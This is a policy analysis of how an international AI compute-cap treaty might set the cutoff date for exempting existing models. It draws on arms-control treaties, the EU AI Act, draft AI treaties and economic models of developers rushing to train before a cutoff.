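# Choosing the cutoff date for exempting existing AI models from a compute cap

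## What a cutoff date decides and which dates a treaty offers

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. During training, chips adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well on its training data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed putting such a cap into an international treaty. By the time such a treaty exists, developers will already have trained models above the limit, so negotiators have to decide which of those models people may keep using. The simplest way is to set a cutoff date and exempt only the models that qualify by then.

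*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most set their threshold in training computation. The reasons are mostly practical. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them possible to find and count. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals forbid training above the threshold, and others only require oversight. The EU's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ FLOP, imposes extra duties.

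*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly two years of continuous work to perform that much computation. Developers passed that level some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling in mid-2025, and the number can only have risen since.

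The ceiling is deliberately set below existing models. Nobody knows at what scale training produces a dangerous model, and the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year as training methods improve. A cap well above the largest existing model would therefore permit much stronger models within a few years. Anyone who wants a cap with some safety margin will probably want one that existing models already exceed.

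Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule. Here it lets the owner of an existing model above the cap keep it and continue running it. The exemption need not cover further training of the same model, which negotiators can limit separately. They can also refuse to grant it at all. START I, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both sides to cut the missiles and bombers they already had. An inspector can watch a crew dismantle a missile in its silo, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the trained numbers themselves), copies sit on computers all over the world and no government can recall them.

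### Cutoff date, qualifying event and binding date

People who argue about "the date" of a cap often mean different things. The cutoff date is the day by which a model must qualify for the exemption. The qualifying event is what must have happened by that day, such as the developer signing a contract for the chips, starting training, finishing it, or releasing the model. The binding date is the day the cap's prohibitions begin to apply. Negotiators can set each of the three separately.

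START I shows how far apart they can lie. The treaty's articles, as printed in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, list by name the missile types that counted as "existing", six American and twelve Soviet, and fix that list as of the date of signature. Another clause reaches further back. Any type of long-range air-launched cruise missile first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988 counted as nuclear, while a type tested later could escape that label if it was non-nuclear and visibly different. That cutoff fell 31 months before anyone signed the treaty. (It worked against the older types, so it is a precedent for the early date and not for the exemption.)

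For newly built weapons, the drafters chose events that an outsider could observe. A land-based missile came under the limits when it first left the factory, and a submarine's launchers did when the submarine first entered the water. A silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. Without the twelve-month backstop, a government could have kept a silo from counting by leaving the last of the concrete unpoured. AI developers could exploit a completion date in a similar way, because they keep adjusting a model long after the main training run and could choose when to call it finished.

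The numerical limits came last. They allowed each side 2,100 missiles and bombers 36 months after the treaty took effect, 1,900 after 60 months and 1,600 after 84 months.

A treaty can also set a cutoff without stating one. If the text forbids only new training runs and has no clause on finished models, every model finished before the ban becomes binding is exempt, so the binding date is the cutoff by default.

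### The treaty's calendar

A treaty usually goes through seven stages, and different people control each of them.

The first date a treaty offers is the day governments announce talks, which they choose themselves. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, the negotiating mandate dates from 19 November 1993 and the talks from January 1994, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). Outsiders learn the subject of the talks that day and often little else. For a compute cap, they might not learn where the limit would be set. Proposed caps span a factor of ten thousand, so a developer could hardly tell whether a planned model would exceed the limit.

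Next, the chair of the talks or one of the delegations publishes a draft. If the draft contains the figure and the cutoff, the day it is published is the announcement date, the first day on which a developer knows enough to act. Governments can bring that date forward by naming both when they announce the talks. The negotiators control the announcement date unless the details leak.

Adoption of the text is harder to schedule, because delegations can set a meeting date without knowing whether they will agree by then. The test-ban negotiators in Geneva still had no consensus on 9 August 1996, after two and a half years of work. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* records that the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty on 10 September.

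Signing began two weeks later, on 24 September. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) defines signing as accepting the text without yet taking on a legal commitment. Two countries making a treaty normally sign on the same day, which can be known a little in advance. A treaty open to all countries has an equally predictable opening day, but each government then signs when it likes, or never. A cutoff "at signature" should therefore mean the day the treaty opens for signature. If it meant each state's own signature, every country would have its own cutoff, and the slowest to sign would get the most generous one.

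Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. It depends on domestic politics, and in the United States it requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. No one can reliably predict the date in advance, but it is exact once a state has ratified. When Tonga ratified the test ban on 7 July 2026, for example, the Secretary-General recorded it the same day in the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) notice. States can also revoke their ratification, as Russia did with the test ban in 2023.

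A formula in the treaty's text determines its entry into force, the day it becomes binding law for its parties. A two-party treaty can enter into force when the parties exchange their ratification documents. A wider one usually requires a set number of ratifications. The test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it, so any one of them can delay it for everyone else. The date will be known only once the last of the 44 ratifies, about six months ahead.

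The last date is the application date, when a particular duty begins. Drafters can set it as a calendar date or, as in START I, as an interval after entry into force. If they use an interval, the application date is as uncertain as the date of entry into force.

### How long the gaps have been

The presidents of the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991, after almost ten years of bargaining, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*. It entered into force three years and four months later, on 5 December 1994. The delay came from the Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991, which the drafters had not planned for. It left strategic nuclear weapons in four countries, and all four had to join the treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. They formally agreed to join in May 1992. Ukraine then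 debated the matter for more than two years, and the United States and Russia rejected its first attempt at ratification, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I*. The final limits took effect in December 2001, more than ten years after the signature that had fixed the list of existing missiles.

The test ban treaty has done far worse. President Clinton signed it on the day it opened, and thirty years later it has still not taken effect, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The treaty has broad support. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), from the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, reports 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. But it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon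 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and the ninth state is Russia.

These two cases were on the slow side. The American-Russian arms treaties of 2002 and 2010 each entered into force the year after they were signed. But START II, signed in January 1993, never did, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) took more than ten years to enter into force after opening for signature. So there is no typical gap between signature and entry into force to plan around. A compute cap that needed only the United States and China could take effect as quickly as the 2010 treaty, if both wanted it. If the cap needed every country with large data centres, any one of them could block it, as with the test ban.

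### Four models on one calendar

Suppose governments announce talks on a compute cap in October of year 1. In March of year 2 they publish a draft with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a cutoff clause. They adopt the text in October of year 2 and sign it that December. The last required ratification arrives in July of year 4, the treaty enters into force in January of year 5, and the cap applies from July of year 5. In this example, the treaty takes 25 months to go from signature to entry into force, less than START I took.

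Four developers each train one model above the cap.

| Model | Contract for chips signed | Training begins | Training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | April, year 1 | August, year 1 |
| B | December, year 1 | February, year 2 | July, year 2 |
| C | April, year 3 | July, year 3 | December, year 3 |
| D | September, year 4 | November, year 4 | March, year 5 |

Developers train all four models lawfully, because the cap doesn't apply until July of year 5. Which of them may stay in use after that depends on the cutoff date and, in two of the seven rows below, also on the qualifying event.

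| Cutoff date set at | Day in the example | Exempt if training must have ended | Exempt if training need only have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks announced | October, year 1 | A | A |
| Draft published | March, year 2 | A | A, B |
| Text adopted | October, year 2 | A, B | A, B |
| Signature | December, year 2 | A, B | A, B |
| Last required ratification | July, year 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Entry into force | January, year 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
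| Application date | July, year 5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Model B's developer has a sympathetic case for an exemption. It had paid for the chips and started work before anyone published a draft, but a strict cutoff at publication would not exempt the model because its training run was unfinished. The developers of C and D signed their contracts long after the draft was public and knew about the cap, yet a late cutoff would exempt their models.

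A late cutoff date leaves time to train more models above the cap and gives developers a reason to hurry. The last models trained before the date are also likely to be the strongest in the exempt group, so the exemption would cover the systems that worried people enough to negotiate a cap. START I took 3.35 years to go from signature to entry into force. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a training run at the end of a gap that long would achieve as much as a run with about forty times the compute at the beginning (3 to the power of 3.35).

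An early date has the opposite fault, because it ties developers to a rule that nobody has adopted. If the cutoff is the date the draft is published, the developer of model C, deciding in year 3 whether to train, can legally go ahead but has to predict whether the treaty will take effect. If it takes effect on schedule, the model becomes unusable in July of year 5, about a year and a half after it was finished. If it never enters into force, as happened with START II, a developer who held back gave up a model for nothing. The adopted text may also differ from the draft. If negotiators raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP on the last night of the talks, every model between those figures is permitted after all, including the ones that cautious developers never trained.

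## Cutoff dates in AI law and in draft AI treaties

Draft agreements mostly cover how high a compute cap should be and how inspectors would enforce it, with at most a sentence or two on existing models. The most detailed provisions for existing models are in a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI smarter than humans. Their draft sets the cutoff at the date the agreement enters into force.

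### A cutoff at entry into force

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP but not owning or running a model, so owners may keep and run models that are already finished. They may also train these models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what a new model may use. This lower cap applies because Article II(7) classes any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, which usually means further training after the main run.

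For gpt-oss-120B, one of the models already above the cap, the allowance is about 2 percent of the original computation. That is probably enough to adapt the model to a new task or correct its faults. The limit is meant to prevent larger modifications.

Scher and colleagues' practical reason for leaving existing models above the cap in use is that developers have published the weights of many of them, and those copies can't be recalled. This reason doesn't apply to models that run only on their developers' own servers, which a government could order switched off. The case for exempting those models is that they are useful, since the draft is meant to preserve the safe use of existing AI while stopping further advances.

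That second reason is weaker than it looks because it depends on what the existing models can do. Scher and colleagues judged the models of 2025, but their cutoff would also exempt later, stronger ones. They accept that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments would then have to control the running of models too, which would take more invasive measures. So their cutoff is safe only if the agreement takes effect before anyone trains such a system.

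The agreement is much stricter about training runs still under way on that day. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a run above the threshold must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the Coalition Technical Body, the agency the agreement would create, approves. The developer might argue that a half-trained model already exists because it has weights, so the rest of the run is post-training. Even if the agency agreed, the developer could use only another 10²³ FLOP. In the example from the previous section, the developer of model D would have to stop two months into the run.

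The post-training cap has a gap because it applies to each run separately, and neither the definitions nor the article on training adds successive runs together. Ten runs just under the limit would use about as much computation as is allowed for a new model. Inspectors from the United States and China would notice, since they would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, but they would have to rely on their own judgement to refuse the tenth run.

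Developers would also have to prove that a model existed on the cutoff date. The draft gives each country 120 days after entry into force to find and declare its larger chip clusters. A developer could finish a model in the third month, on chips that no inspector has seen, and claim that it predated the cutoff. It is uncertain how much hardware could escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

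Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through the declarations that countries make when they join an agreement. Before those declarations, outsiders have to rely mainly on a developer's own records to know when a model was trained, unless governments started keeping a register earlier. This is an argument for setting the cutoff at entry into force rather than at an earlier date. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026) describes a gradual route to adoption in which the United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and would later notify each other of major training runs, all before they negotiated any limits. This would give them a dated list of large runs to use when negotiating a cutoff.

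The summary gives the same three thresholds as the draft. It omits the entry-into-force rule, but it greatly condenses a document of more than fifty pages, so the omission doesn't indicate that MIRI has dropped the rule.

### Changing the cap at once

Article III of the draft lets the head of the Technical Body, the Director-General, change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, has a council of fifteen countries. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, they decide by majority vote.

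The Director-General's power to lower the cap is meant for surprises, such as a new training method that achieves the same results with far less computation. If the lower cap applies on the day developers hear of it, they also have no time to rush through a last large run. But the Director-General can't do anything about a rush before the treaty enters into force, because the office doesn't exist until then.

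Each reduction again raises the question of whether to exempt models that developers trained legally under the old cap. The draft forbids only training, so people could keep using those models. In effect, the cutoff for each reduction is the day the Director-General announces it.

### Drafts without a cutoff

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed that countries prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exemption for existing models. Taken literally, the text would make every model above the cap illegal in a country on the day the treaty took effect there. GPT-4 was already on sale when Miotti published the draft, and according to MIRI it was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times his limit.

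With no exemption, developers have much less reason to hurry, because they lose any model above the cap when the treaty takes effect, although they can earn money from it until then. Such a treaty would be hard to enforce, though. Miotti's article on emergency plans gives withdrawing online access as an example of how governments could stop a dangerous model from spreading. That works for a model on a company's servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. His ban on possession would make everyone with such a copy an offender, and most governments would probably not want to pursue them.

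The draft also gives each country its own date. It takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries without a large AI developer could bring it into force. Any other country is bound 30 days after it ratifies. The last country to ratify therefore keeps its models longest, the same fault as in a cutoff set at each state's own signature.

Miotti expects the cap to be lowered repeatedly as training methods improve, and would have the parties meet at least once a year to review it. Under a ban on possession, each reduction would outlaw models that people had been using lawfully. The more that businesses depend on a model, the harder it becomes for governments to vote for a cap that forbids it.

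*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, also calls on the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps immediately, before any treaty exists, and proposes that the first country to do so draft the treaty. Each national law would need its own rule for existing models, and the treaty's negotiators would then have to reconcile those rules.

The proposed caps have since diverged. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a figure. They list a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and colleagues published in 2025. This is a thousand times Miotti's 2023 figure. The table also includes his earlier draft and a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above his lower figure.

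| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Oversight or restrictions begin at (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty draft | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Bilge, 2023 blueprint | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The lower the cap, the more models need an exemption. According to the estimate MIRI quotes, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and about 30 exceeded 10²⁵. Probably no model that year exceeded 10²⁷, but a cap at that level would still need a cutoff date because a developer could exceed it before it became binding.

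*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. Its discussion of thresholds covers how an expert panel should revise them, but doesn't mention existing models or a cutoff date. If a treaty followed the proposal without adding a cutoff date, the cutoff would default to the date the treaty became binding.

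The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The word "new" suggests that finished models may stay, but leaves unclear what happens to runs already in progress. When someone trains an existing model further, Aguirre counts the original model's training compute toward the limit, so the owner of a model near the limit could add very little. MIRI's draft gives such an owner a new allowance for further training.

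Aguirre proposes that the United States pause first and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. A company that obeyed might therefore give up a model for a cap that soon lapsed. He also points out that a deployed system is very hard to withdraw, and that once a system is finished, people are under pressure to use it and tempted to steal it. This counts against relying on an early cutoff alone. If developers may still train a model after the cutoff, as with model C in the earlier example, the treaty depends on them later switching off something they have paid for and other people want.

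### The cutoff in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a cutoff date for existing AI in binding law. Its AI Act doesn't cap training, but Article 111 sets out how the Act treats AI that was on the market before its rules applied.

Under Article 111(3), a company that placed a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. For later models, the duties apply from the start. They include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If a model counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must also assess and reduce that risk.

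The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, Parliament and the member states reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The cutoff came a year later, on the day the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Legislators therefore chose the latest of these four dates, about twenty months after the deal and more than four years after the proposal.

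A model gets the two extra years only if it was released before the cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late. The main training was almost certainly finished by 2 August, so a cutoff based on the end of training would probably have given OpenAI the extra time.

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer brought a release forward to beat the date, and OpenAI evidently didn't think it was worth releasing its model five days earlier. Developers might still rush to beat the cutoff for a compute cap, because missing it could mean losing the whole model. Missing the EU date only meant doing paperwork and safety tests two years sooner, and Scholefield and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta already reported testing for some dangerous capabilities. The Commission also couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August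 2026.

### How the 2026 amendment moved a cutoff

Article 111(2) is closer to a real exemption. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the cutoff only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but for the others the exemption has no end date. Like MIRI's cap on post-training, the design condition limits how much an exempt system can be changed, though MIRI set a number and the EU left "significant" open to argument.

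The original cutoff was 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk rules were due to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The cutoff follows the application date, so it moved too, and companies gained sixteen or twenty-four months to put more exempt systems on the market.

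Under the amendment, once a company has lawfully marketed one unit before the cutoff, further units of the same type and model are also covered, provided the design stays the same. This is sensible because otherwise some of a manufacturer's identical devices would be legal and others wouldn't, depending on when each was sold.

The objection to the postponement is that it widens a loophole. A company can sell a single unit shortly before the cutoff and go on selling unchanged copies for years, and the postponement gives it longer to make that first sale. A compute cap would have a worse version of this problem, since copying a model costs almost nothing. If release to one customer were enough to qualify, a developer could release a model to one customer the day before the cutoff and to everyone else afterwards. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring wider release, or by limiting exempt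 models to the scale of use they had on the cutoff date.

### The state of talks in October 2026

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have announced a compute cap or a cutoff date for one. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

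Pressure for firmer measures has come partly from the companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither commitment limits how much computation a company may use.

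The US government has shown little sign of wanting a limit. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Governments haven't reached the first date on the treaty calendar. They have agreed to talk about AI, but not about a cap. The incident channel resembles an early step on MIRI's route to an agreement, in which officials in the two countries set up secure lines of communication. MIRI would also have them notify each other of major training runs at that stage, but no such arrangement appears in the published accounts of the dialogue.

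## How a gap before the cutoff rewards early training

Once governments announce a compute cap, any developer with enough chips has to decide whether to train its next large model early. If it waits, it may lose the right to train the model at all. Training early means paying for extra chips or taking them away from customers, and using methods that the developer could have improved over another few months.

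### The developer's choice

Let p be the chance that the cap takes effect, V the value, net of normal training costs, of having an exempt model above the cap from then on, and c the extra cost of hurrying. If the treaty fails, the developer could have trained the same model at its own pace, so it gained nothing by spending c.

With a cutoff at entry into force, a model finished in time is exempt whenever the cap takes effect. Hurrying therefore pays if

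pV > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that V is $10 billion, c is $1 billion and p is 0.3. The expected gain is $3 billion, three times the cost, so the developer hurries even though it expects the treaty to fail. It would do so at any p above 0.1.

If the cutoff is the announcement date, a model finished later is exempt only if negotiators change or drop that date. Let q be the chance that the announced cutoff survives into the final text. Hurrying now pays if

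p(1 − q)V > c

With the same figures, the left side is $3 billion times (1 − q), which exceeds $1 billion as long as q is below two thirds. A developer who gives the date a 60 percent chance of surviving still hurries. So publishing an early date stops a rush only if developers believe the date is more than twice as likely to survive as not.

A developer who hurries and guesses wrong also has to withdraw a model. Call that loss L. It includes training costs the developer hasn't earned back and anything it owes to customers who built products on the model. The condition becomes

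p[(1 − q)V − qL] > c

If L is $2 billion, a q above 56 percent is enough to deter hurrying. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p, with V and c unchanged.

| Chance that the cap takes effect (p) | q needed to deter hurrying if L is zero | q needed if L is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 67% | 56% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 74% |

As a treaty becomes more likely, the cutoff date has to be more credible. If negotiators settle everything except the cutoff, developers will have more reason to rush their training.

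The threat of withdrawal may be weaker than this suggests, because a developer can earn money from a model before having to withdraw it. In the earlier example, the developer of model C could sell access for about a year and a half. If the model earned $2 billion more than it cost in that time, L would be minus $2 billion, and at p = 0.3 only a q above 83 percent would deter the developer. The extra cost c can also be negative. A company that profits from releasing its model before its rivals will hurry even if no treaty is expected, and the cutoff then affects only whether it may keep the model.

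V is higher the further the model exceeds the cap. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, developers working under the cap would take about two years to match a model trained with ten times the permitted compute, and a little over six years to match one trained with a thousand times. A developer rushing to train before the cutoff therefore gains most by training the largest model it can. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction makes the cap safer, but it would also raise V, because an exempt model would keep its lead for longer.

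Developers also affect each other's chances. Suppose q is 90 percent if most of them hold back, but 50 percent if most of them hurry, because governments would then face many companies with finished models and paying customers. With p at 0.3 and L at zero, a developer who hurries alone spends $1 billion to gain $0.3 billion on average. If everyone else is hurrying too, the average gain is $1.5 billion, which exceeds the cost unless V has dropped by more than a third because so many rivals also hold exempt models. The same announced date could therefore lead most developers to hold back or most to hurry, depending on what they expect each other to do.

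### How much training fits in a gap

A rush matters only if the gap is long enough to train something above the cap. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 chips, that gives

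100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

In September 2024 a cluster of that size, Colossus 1, was the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 1's successor, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, as the largest data centre by computing power, with chips equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. On the same assumptions, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

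| | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 29 minutes |
| Time to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 5 hours |
| Time to pass 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 20 days |
| Compute in a 90-day gap | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Compute in a gap as long as START I's | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A short gap before the cutoff can keep developers from exceeding a high cap, but not a low one. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and the largest cluster has 100,000 H100s, a developer who starts training on announcement day will have reached only a third of the limit after 90 days. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same developer passes it in seven hours, before any government could ratify anything, and can finish a model 300 times over the limit in 90 days. Anyone who wants a cap as low as MIRI's therefore has to assume that developers can exceed it in any gap.

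High caps are losing their advantage as clusters grow, because developers can exceed them sooner. Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks, and even the quicker arms treaties took longer than that to enter into force. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, which would cut the time to about eight days.

These are the fastest possible times, except that 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the speed of an H100. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a whole data centre needn't serve a single training run. Developers also spend weeks or months preparing data and testing small versions before a large run, and more time adjusting the model afterwards. These details don't change the result for a low cap. Colossus 2 would still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two days if the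 estimate for it were a hundred times too high.

Today's clusters are a poor guide to what developers could train by the end of a gap of several years. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, although it expects nothing much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. If the trend then resumed and held over a gap as long as START I's, the largest site would be about 50 times as big at the end as at the beginning. The trend is based on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them to allow for measurement error, it got growth rates that would put the multiple anywhere from 16 to more than 200. Better training methods would also multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by about 40. On the central figures, a run at the end of the gap would achieve as much as a run of the same length at the beginning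 would with 2,000 times the compute.

A long gap enlarges the exempt group even if no developer speeds up training to beat the cutoff. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by projecting total AI compute and assuming that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had since 2017. They counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Above 10²⁶ FLOP they expected 45 to 148, up from two. Their data leave out many less prominent models, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. They also expected the number of models added to grow each year, so the last year of a gap would add the most exempt models.

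### Announced limits on fossil fuels

Economists have studied a similar rush in response to climate policy. In 2008 Hans-Werner Sinn argued that if governments announce future limits on fossil fuels, the owners of oil and coal will sell more now, while they still can. He called this the green paradox.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, illustrate this effect with a fixed stock of oil that costs nothing to extract. Owners leave some in the ground because they expect its price to rise at the rate of interest, assumed to be 3 percent. Given the paper's estimate of how buyers respond to price, sales fall by about 1.8 percent a year. If a law limits consumption from 2050, owners can't sell part of the oil they would have sold between 2050 and 2110, so they sell it before 2050 instead. This lowers the price today.

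Norman and Schlenker tested this with Waxman-Markey, an American climate bill from 2009 that never became law. People could bet on its passage in a prediction market, and the price of the bet gave a daily estimate of p. On days when the odds rose, the price of oil futures fell, and futures for delivery furthest ahead fell most. The effect was strongest on days when the odds moved a lot, usually because of committee meetings scheduled well in advance, which makes it less likely that cheap oil was improving the bill's chances. They estimate that passing the bill would have immediately raised world oil consumption by 2 percent, and that debating it raised consumption by a total of 8 million tonnes, which they equate to roughly a day's use.

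That is a small rush, and a study of a law that did pass found even less. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) examined the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power stations. The program became law in November 1990, and the limits began in January 1995. Coal prices fell in between, as the theory predicts, but power stations overall didn't burn significantly more coal or switch to dirtier coal. Most bought their coal under contracts lasting about ten years, so few could take advantage of the lower price. Those with more freedom to buy on the open market did burn more.

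AI developers have a stronger motive than these power companies did. Burning extra coal in 1993 gave a company no right to burn more in 1995, because the programme based its emission allowances on fuel use in 1985–87, which worked like a cutoff several years before the law. By contrast, training a model before a late cutoff gives the developer a right that lasts as long as the exemption. The developer can also redirect its own chips at short notice, without waiting for a ten-year contract to expire.

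But the comparison with oil is weakened because an oil company can sell in 2027 what it would have sold in 2050, while a developer can't use its 2050 chips in 2027. The developer can only take chips from other work or buy more of them early. Di Maria and colleagues mention a model that is closer to this situation. It needs no scarce resource, and firms that expect a new policy invest in equipment beforehand and pollute more as a result. Much of the other research is abstract theory, and Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf complain in *Going Full Circle* that most contributions don't try to assess how much the effect matters for policy.

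Earlier American laws set emission standards only for new power stations, so owners kept their old boilers running for longer. Owners of exempt AI models would probably also keep them in use for longer after the cutoff, since they couldn't legally train a replacement of the same size.

### Governments in the gap

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a cap with a cutoff at entry into force, and each can order its developers to hold back on training until then. If China holds back, the United States can gain a lead by training, and the treaty will preserve that lead. If China trains, the United States has to train as well or enter the treaty behind. China faces the same choice. So both train, although both might prefer that neither did.

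Companies face the same problem. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Anthropic has made the point about itself, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Lawfare). For countries, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that held back alone through a gap as long as START I's would probably enter the treaty well behind.

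Exempt models also help a government negotiate the treaty. A government whose companies already have strong exempt models loses less if its rival walks away, so it can wait longer for better terms. It can also offer to retire some of them in return for a concession. If the treaty needs its ratification, it could find a reason to delay the vote and lengthen the gap, for example if its best developer needed another four months.

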